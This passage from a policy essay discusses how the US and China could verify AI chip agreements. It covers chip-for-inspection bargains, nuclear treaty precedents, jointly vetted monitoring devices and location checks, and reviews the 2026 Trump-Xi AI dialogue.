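The United States could try to recreate the bargain by offering China better chips in return for checks. It already licenses sales of the H200, but Stan (2026) reported in September, in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, that the licensed chips were still not reaching China. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said there had been a "paucity of orders" as China built up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions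 should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Chinese commentators were more confident, arguing in July that further American controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency (Asia Times, 2026). They were not speaking for the government. But if they are right, an offer of second-best chips will become less attractive each year, and the United States would gain by making the offer sooner.

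A better offer would carry a serious risk. An H200 does arithmetic at about the same peak speed as an H100, so 29,000 of them could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If the United States sold China 100,000 H200s in exchange for inspections, China could carry out three such runs at once. Location checks would not reveal those runs, so the bargain would make sense only if other checks showed how the owner used the chips.

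India's first nuclear test shows the danger of supplying technology before the checks are strong enough. In the 1950s Canada provided a research reactor and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes but did not accept IAEA inspections of the reactor. In 1974 India used plutonium from the reactor in a nuclear explosion.

The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a better model for rivals. Each side kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, for 13 years. Neither country had supplied the other's missiles. They accepted inspectors because each wanted to see that the other was keeping the treaty. China is more likely to accept chip checks so that it can verify American compliance in return than to help the United States stop smuggling.

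### What would make a shared system acceptable?

The United States would not have to abolish its export controls before negotiating. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would begin as the only members of an executive council and would support each other's independent efforts to check compliance. Treaty members would still use export controls, but to keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment inside the monitored system. China would then help run the controls instead of being their main target. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would give up America's lead in AI, and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

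**Designs that both sides have examined.** Baker and colleagues recommend developing open, heavily tested designs for a chip's security features and then persuading chipmakers to adopt them. Existing chips would need separate monitoring devices. If the two countries needed 1,000 of these, they could build 1,300 to a public design and let each side randomly choose 150 to take apart. If someone had altered 1% of the devices, dismantling 300 would give at least a 95% chance of finding an altered one. Both sides would have to guard the remaining 1,000 until they had installed and sealed them.

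Dismantling devices would not reveal a design flaw that both sides had overlooked. Each government would need its own experts to attack the design before installation, and a way to replace the devices if a flaw appeared later.

Nvidia now decides which keys belong to genuine Nvidia chips. In a shared system, American and Chinese inspectors could visit each site together, record every chip's public key in a register and both sign the entry. Neither government could then add or remove a chip alone. A third party, perhaps a neutral country, could keep another copy of the register to help settle disputes between the two governments. Joint signatures would not stop an owner from extracting a chip's private key, so the seals and inspections would still be necessary.

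If each side timed the chips' replies with its own landmark servers, the results might differ because of a bad network connection or a false reading by either side. The agreement should require an inspection when the results differ, and neither government's reading should be enough to prove a violation. Otherwise, whoever controlled one server could invent an accusation or block one.

Equal rules would place a larger burden on the United States than on China. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so inspecting the same share of each country's capacity would mean far more inspections in America. Amazon and Microsoft would have to let in inspectors from a neutral organisation and others who might report to a Chinese agency.

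In its 1998 law carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress accepted the same inspections as other countries but let the president refuse any that could threaten national security. China would surely demand the same right in a chip agreement. But an exempt military site with 100,000 chips could do enough training to break the agreement, and the other country couldn't see inside. Any exemption would therefore need a limit on the number of chips it covered and a way to count them from outside the secret areas.

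**Limits on data.** A complete Chinese register would include smuggled chips, probably hundreds of thousands of them. If BIS could see their serial numbers, it could trace them to the original buyers and prosecute the sellers. China would therefore have a strong reason to leave those chips off the register, which would create the kind of hidden stock that a treaty is meant to prevent.

The agreement could prevent this by barring governments from using the register in export cases, at least for chips already in China when it took effect. A neutral team could compare serial numbers with the manufacturers' sales records and tell the governments only how many chips were missing. The United States would dislike letting smugglers keep their profits, and Congress might call it an amnesty. But insisting on punishing them would probably make the count less complete.

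Other limits would be easier to agree on. The standard IAEA agreement requires the agency to protect commercial secrets and lets a country refuse a particular inspector. A chip agreement could include similar terms, limit stored data to whether a chip passed its check, and ban any function that lets one government switch off the other's chips.

### What did the 2026 talks agree?

The US and Chinese governments have started talking about AI, but they are at a much earlier stage than negotiating checks on chips. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days later, after Xi's state visit, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they had agreed to continue the dialogue in November and create a channel for AI-related incidents.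 The White House announced the same two steps.

The official American and Chinese texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical. The main difference is that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. Both say the dialogue will cover risks and benefits, but neither mentions inspections, chip locations or any other way to check a promise.

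The incident channel is also unfinished. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear in September what kind of incident would justify using it. By mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A warning sent through the channel would not be verification, because it would depend on what the sender chose to disclose.

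Bessent described a broader agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list those subjects. Sharing test methods could eventually help with a treaty on safety tests, but a country can explain its methods without letting anyone confirm that it used them.

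Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In public, however, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. The new American rule on remote access to chips took effect the day they met.

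The leaders' most specific promise, as Bessent described it, was that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Location checks could not verify the promise, because a chip's position does not show whether an officer approved an attack.

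Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised verification at the UN Security Council in September. Roytburg reports that Amodei proposed starting with limits every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would next build systems to verify one another's commitments, and then a global alert system. The United States and China have instead begun with alerts, which require less trust because neither side has to admit an inspector. Trump told the UN that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

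Because the dialogue is part of the trade consultations, the same negotiators could offer China better access to chips in exchange for checks, as the United States once offered reactors. But a quarrel over tariffs or smuggling could also stop the safety talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has said that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, EconoTimes reports.

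Location checks could suit such an exchange. Each country could let the other time the replies of a few hundred chips at one ordinary commercial data centre, using servers that both had examined. Both countries would learn how often chips fail the check even when they are where they should be, and neither would have to reveal a full list of sites. Trump and Xi may meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but neither government has publicly proposed such a test.
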